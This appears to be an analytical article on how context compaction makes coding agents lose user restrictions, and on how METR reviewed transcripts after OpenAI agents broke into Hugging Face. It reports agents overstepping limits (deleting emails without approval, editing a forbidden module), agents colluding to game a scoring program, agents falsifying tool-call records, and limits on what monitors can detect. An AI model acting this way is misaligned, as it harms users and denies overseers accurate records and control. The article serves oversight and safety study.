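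*OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* reports that OpenAI reduced Codex's default input window for GPT-5.6 from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. An agent that compacts at 90% of the window and restarts with 20,000 tokens would compact eight times instead of six during a job that generates 2 million tokens. OpenAI gave no reason for the change. Cost may have played a part, since OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Astra above the same 272,000-token length.

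### An invented session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an online shop's old payment library in 14 modules, but to leave the refunds module alone until the accountant approves the change. After three hours, the agent has updated 11 modules and filled its context window.

The model writes a summary of about 3,000 tokens. It states the goal, lists the 11 finished modules, describes a test that still fails and gives the next step, which is to update the remaining modules. It omits the sentence about refunds.

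The agent starts again from the summary. It searches the code for the old library, finds it in three modules, one of which handles refunds, and replaces it in all three. The tests pass, and the agent reports that the job is complete.

Everything in the summary was true, and the agent could have recovered most other missing details from the files. If the summary had left out a finished module, for example, the code would have shown that the new library was already there. But a module that the agent has left alone on purpose looks the same as one it has not reached yet.

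This example assumes an ordinary summary. Codex's current method may keep the developer's original message, in which case the restriction would survive.

### The OpenClaw inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, had lost one of her instructions during compaction (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She said she had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction.

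Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue's posts include a screenshot of the agent running deletion commands, but her own account is the only public evidence that compaction was the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but was unsure whether she had missed any.

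The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. The screenshot shows three messages telling it to stop within about two minutes, and she had to run to the computer. A safeguard against lost instructions would not have given her a working way to stop the agent from her phone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and tools to read and delete emails, and told it not to act until instructed. They compacted the session when it exceeded 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

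| Condition | Sessions with unauthorized deletions |
| --- | --- |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). This makes Yue's explanation plausible, although the experiment used a different model from hers, or at least one she has not named. The sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each with five versions of the message, so they are not 100 independent trials.

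### How often restrictions survive

Wang and colleagues then measured the problem more widely by inserting instructions, such as a request to show a draft before sending any email, into long chats, agent sessions and research tasks. After they compacted these texts with several methods, only 17% of the instructions remained on average.

Instructions near the beginning, where users often set the rules, were generally the most likely to disappear. In agent sessions, about 90% of the instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the rate fell as the history grew. The summaries stayed roughly the same size, so each part of a longer history had less room. Calling an instruction important helped somewhat, raising the survival rate from 24.4% to 38.3% with one of the better methods.

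The 17% average loss is probably larger than the loss in a leading coding agent. Most of the methods used small or open models, and two did not use a language model to write the summary. The researchers also built many of the test histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, whereas a real coding session usually concerns a single project.

Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction. A second judge model put the figure at 75.5%. The losses depended heavily on the type of instruction:

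| Type of instruction | Share lost |
| --- | --- |
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. The summary may omit a prohibition because the model can continue without it, as the agent in the invented session did.

The researchers also tested stronger models on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules against cheating forbid the agent from copying the original, using the internet or submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the researchers had told the models to keep constraints in their summaries. Some of this rise may reflect the mix of models, because the GPT models dropped more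 rules and probably supplied most of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

The agents that cheated in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start the cheating. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating may even have caused the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

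Benchmark scores barely reflected the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Early compaction did lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark, from about 60% to 38%. Regular summaries improved the accuracy of the search agents that Xia and colleagues studied. A company could therefore test compaction, find that its agent still completes its tasks, and miss that the agent no longer has its restrictions.

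### Keeping rules out of the summary

One remedy is to store users' restrictions separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction to a list, and attach the list to the summary after compaction. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions survived. On two-option questions testing whether a model followed them, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

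The method reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a restriction that appears in a project file. The list also has to be updated as the user's decisions change. Once the accountant approves the refunds change, an old entry could stop the agent from finishing the job.

Developers can also put standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Memories* recommends using this file, rather than Codex's memory of earlier sessions, for rules that must always apply. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in such files, and that unclear or conflicting ones may make it stop work early.

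Repeating a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, as the 13 sessions with unauthorized deletions show. For serious risks, it is safer to remove the agent's ability to take the forbidden action. Codex has a sandbox that can limit which folders the agent can change. If the refunds folder isn't one of them, the agent can't edit it with sandboxed commands, no matter what the summary omits. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers need their own limits.

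### Notes and searchable history

With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI introduced a different way for Codex to continue after the window fills. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next, and if the notes omit a requirement or a test result, it can search for it in the original messages and tool results from earlier windows. OpenAI explained that repeated compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed.

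The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. According to a user forum thread, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, the software tracks how many tokens the session has left and saves notes and history, and the model can decide to start a fresh window. The fresh window begins with the standing instructions and active files but no summary of the session, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), a post on an independent site about Codex.

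In the invented session, the agent could have written down the restriction on refunds as soon as the developer gave it. Even without a note, a search for "refunds" before editing that module would have found the developer's message. But once a restriction is no longer in the window, the agent may not think to search for it, because it may have no reason to suspect that one exists. Astra's near-perfect retrieval from a full window doesn't help with text that has dropped out of it.

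OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how many instructions survive with the new method. The closest published test is by Salle and colleagues, who saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This improved no model's scores and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark from 38% to about 24%. They tested models older than Astra and did not report whether the file helped agents follow their restrictions, so the new method may still do better.

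### Claude's memory files

Anthropic's version of this idea is file-based memory, in which the model writes notes to files outside the context window and can read them later. When Anthropic had its models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game that rewards planning over many battles, this memory improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

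Anthropic did not publish the scores behind this comparison, so the gains could be from 10% to 40% for one model and from 10% to 20% for the other, or much smaller. The comparison suggests that Fable 5 writes more useful notes or uses them better. It doesn't show whether notes work better than compaction, or whether they preserve restrictions as well as strategies for winning a game.

Memory files contain only what the model wrote down. Codex's searchable history also keeps details that seemed unimportant at the time, which helps when one from the first hour becomes relevant in the tenth.

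### The record a reviewer needs

In the invented session, a reviewer who read only the summary and the work after it would find nothing wrong, because the agent followed the summary's instruction to update the remaining modules. The evidence of a violation is in the developer's first message, which is no longer in the window.

A summary is also the agent's own account of its work, so a reviewer who relies on it trusts the agent to mention its mistakes. Codex's current method gives reviewers even less to read, because OpenAI describes the encrypted item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Salle et al. and Wang et al. counted lost instructions by having models read the summaries. Outside researchers can't do that with an encrypted item, so they have to infer its contents from the agent's behavior.

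Companies therefore need to keep the full transcript, including the user's messages, every tool call and its result, and each readable summary or note. The summaries also let a reviewer check when a restriction disappeared. OpenAI tells developers that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests smaller and faster, but developers who do this should save the dropped material elsewhere first. Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI does not retain their data, so they can't count on OpenAI to have a copy.

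*Codex CLI v0.153.0* reports that compaction used to erase the record of past decisions by Guardian, a component that reviews Codex's actions for safety. Guardian could therefore reconsider an action it had already refused. The post reports that OpenAI fixed this on September 3, 2026.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Context handling can also change how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal itself. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two versions of the harness that connects the model to the games.

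With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other version, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
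| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each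 change, so the effect of compaction alone is unknown.

Both harnesses are reasonable. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fairer, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what customers get. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher score, but customers who use those features do get the better performance.

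Mixing scores from the two harnesses makes progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an increase of 55 points instead of 92.

### What evaluators should disclose

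ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels. For other long tasks, a reader needs to know:

- the model, its reasoning effort and the version of the agent software
- the usable window, and the length at which the software truncates or compacts
- what the software keeps, including earlier reasoning, and what it drops
- which model writes the summaries, and with what instructions
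- whether the agent can save notes or search its history
- whether the software repeats the task's rules after each compaction
- how many compactions each run went through, and what it cost

A software update can change the result even when the model stays the same. After OpenAI reduced Codex's default window, GPT-5.6 would compact sooner in a long session. The model that writes the summaries can matter just as much. When Salle and colleagues had the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark fell from 59% to 43%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed about the same.

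The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous should use the strongest setup available to users. Testing Astra only with the standard harness would have greatly underestimated its ability to learn new environments. An evaluator testing whether an agent respects restrictions should instead use the product's normal settings, run the agent long enough to trigger several compactions, and report broken rules separately from completed tasks.

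The number of compactions shows whether a run tested compaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores hardly changed when Salle and colleagues moved the limit, but its history grew so slowly that it rarely reached the limit.

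## Reviewing agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

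### The break-in

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking together for a way to trick the scoring program. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, most of them on July 11, and Hugging Face shut out the last ones on July 13. OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

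### What METR received

METR had two main sets of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. About 63,000 of these were messages, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 175 hours to read them all. The other contained transcripts of each agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

METR doesn't give the total length of the transcripts, and OpenAI removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, they would total 3.9 billion and fill 3,900 windows of a million tokens each. At 50 hours per million tokens, a person would need 195,000 hours to read everything once, or 98 years of full-time work. If they averaged one million tokens, it would still take 33 years. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could process 3.9 billion tokens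 in about ten minutes.

The first transcripts METR received were a poor basis for conclusions. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, METR drew 100 random messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the agents for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

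OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were also in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. If the set had been missing 5% of the authors, the chance of a result this good would have been less than 4%. METR also learned from the fuller set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which changed its findings.

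### How a model read the transcripts

The review had four steps:

1. METR described a behavior, such as deceiving people, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched every context window in the transcripts for it. METR ran 12 of these sweeps.
2. For each window, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. Other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, followed up in the transcripts and wrote reports.
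4. The investigators read reports and checked selected passages themselves.

The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents that did it wrote well over a thousand pages of reports on the transcripts. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take 33 hours to read, so the investigators could not fully check even these reports.

The reports contained serious errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's account did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other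 agents had approved the submission.

METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model. This would have been a useful check because two unrelated models are less likely to explain away an agent's behavior in the same way, and a person could start by reviewing the cases where they disagree.

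### What the agents wanted

At first it seemed that the agents had wanted to steal answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes OpenAI's early account in this way. The agents' reasoning points to a different main motive. METR had its analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
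| --- | --- |
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the model had to assign each agent one main reason, it assigned the scoring program to about 60% and solutions or transcripts to about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the labels in detail, so the interest in the scoring program is better established than the exact percentages.

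A reviewer who saw only the agents' actions would have found them searching private datasets and could reasonably have concluded that they wanted the answers. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected a program to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not using one.

The same mistaken belief led agents to tamper with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls the agent had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but the sweep missed some, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. A complete transcript can still be inaccurate, so a company also needs a separate log that the agent can't change, for reviewers to compare it with.

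### Reading a sample or reading everything

During its first visit, METR looked for some behaviors in only 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts. A random sample of 30 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, but it is much more likely to miss rarer behavior. A later sweep of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. A sample of 30 would have had a 7% to 13% chance of including at least one of their transcripts.

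A model that reads everything can still overlook things, and even leading models miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts. People therefore need to read some randomly chosen passages that the model did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms without showing what it missed.

### What METR could not settle

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. These limits excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. Some readers on LessWrong argued that an investigation on these terms should not count as independent. METR published the model's errors and the gaps in the data, which makes the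 report more credible but doesn't make up for the questions METR was not allowed to ask.

Even unlimited access to the transcripts would not have shown whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable, or if they had believed that people were watching. Answering that would have required running the agents again under different conditions. METR could not do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted the files.

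### Why one record may not be enough

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies a simpler question of this kind. An assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks which delivery address is on file. The assistant gives a plausible address. If it belongs to another customer, the assistant has leaked private data, but the conversation looks the same either way. The company can check whose address it is by running the request again after changing only the other customer's data. If the address in the answer changes too, the assistant took it from the wrong customer's record.

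For any monitor that reads a single record,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of leaks differ from those of clean sessions. It is 0 if the two kinds of record look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike.

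To prove this, let A be the set of records the monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the difference between the probabilities that a clean record and a leaking record are in A. TV is by definition the largest such difference that any set can produce. In the address example, TV is 0, so every monitor scores 50% on average, no matter how capable it is or how long the record is.

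Xu tested this with customer data of 40 kinds. These are the average scores:

| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two sessions with different data for the other customer | 65.8% | 90.0% |

In the upper right cell, having the monitor imagine the second session did not help. The lower row shows that monitors also need to be told what to compare. Such instructions also helped when a single record contained a clear sign of a leak, such as a blood type given as an address. Seven models averaged 58.9% on these cases, and 83.8% after Xu told them to check whether the value suited the question. For the same reason, it was sensible for METR to name one behavior to look for in each sweep.

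Comparing a session with a second run is also difficult, because a model may word its answer differently each time. Monitors that compared only the requested value missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When Xu had them flag any difference, they flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

### Two monitors that failed on long sessions

Xu also placed the request in the middle of longer agent sessions, with 2 to 64 turns. Monitors that read one record averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. They were already guessing in shorter sessions, so the added length did not lower their scores.

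With two records and the comparison rule, the average score declined smoothly as the sessions grew. The decline came from two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which lost up to 39 points, going from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points.

Suppose seven monitors start at 95%, and five stay there while two fall to 56%. The average falls 11 points to 84%, but a company will lose either nothing or 39 points, depending on which monitor it uses. Xu found nothing in the scores on short sessions that predicted which monitors would fail, so the company has to test its own monitor on sessions as long as those it will review.

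The experiment is a weak guide to current models because the seven monitors included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the sessions were artificial, and 64 turns is short compared with METR's transcripts. It does show that a good average result doesn't justify trusting a particular monitor.

### How OpenAI monitors Astra

METR read the transcripts weeks after the attack. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI also checks agents while they work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a request to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the classifiers may also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

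OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitor receives the input, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements gives the monitor's recall or false alarm rate for sessions of different lengths, so customers can't tell from them how well it works after several hours.

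OpenAI already monitored its own agents before the break-in. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that read the full record of every session in the company's standard internal coding tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a security test, for which OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the main problem in July was that the safeguards did not cover these agents, and a monitor with a larger context window would not have helped. OpenAI has since begun monitoring full transcripts, including reasoning, in its internal work on Astra and similar models.

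Astra may also leave reviewers less written evidence of motive. METR could study motive because the agents wrote down their goals. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the model was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a significant decline in monitorability, even for monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

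OpenAI also reports that, in a test based on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra may therefore cause fewer incidents, but investigators could find it harder to explain the ones that happen.

### Privacy and the need to keep records

A monitor that covers all tool use also processes customers' files and commands. OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to eligible API customers. It is also testing Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen monitoring while protecting privacy. In the launch announcement, OpenAI does not explain how this works.

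Live monitoring could be more private than later investigation, because a monitor could in principle check a session and keep nothing, whereas METR's work depended on stored transcripts. OpenAI handed over the fuller set on August 15, 35 days after the main attack, and a rule that deleted everything after 30 days could have destroyed it. Customers who store their agents' transcripts themselves should therefore keep them for several months if the agents can do serious damage, and limit who may open them.

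### What a larger window gives the reviewer

A monitor that can read a whole session at once can link a restriction in the first message to a violation hours later, and a summary may hide that link. But no current context window could have held all the evidence, because many of METR's transcripts were several times longer than a million tokens and the attack involved about 700 agents.

METR connected the records in another way. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read in each context window. METR then matched these messages across transcripts, which showed who had influenced whom. Xu cites a related experiment in which harmful changes were spread over several code submissions. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the submissions did much better than monitors that simply received more of the history.

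Filling the window also costs more. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, reading the supposed 3.9 billion tokens once would cost $39,000 in requests of up to 272,000 tokens, or $78,000 in longer requests, where the input price doubles. Reading them twelve times, once for each question, would cost $468,000 or $936,000, not counting the model's answers. Prompt caching could save much of this if each question came after the same text.

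It would make sense to use short requests for the first reading and full windows only for the sessions it flags. If it flagged 5% of the transcripts, rereading those in full windows would add about $3,900. The first reading would miss violations visible only across a whole session, so the second should also include a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The investigators would still have to choose which passages to check themselves, because a person would need 150 hours to read a single transcript of 3 million tokens.
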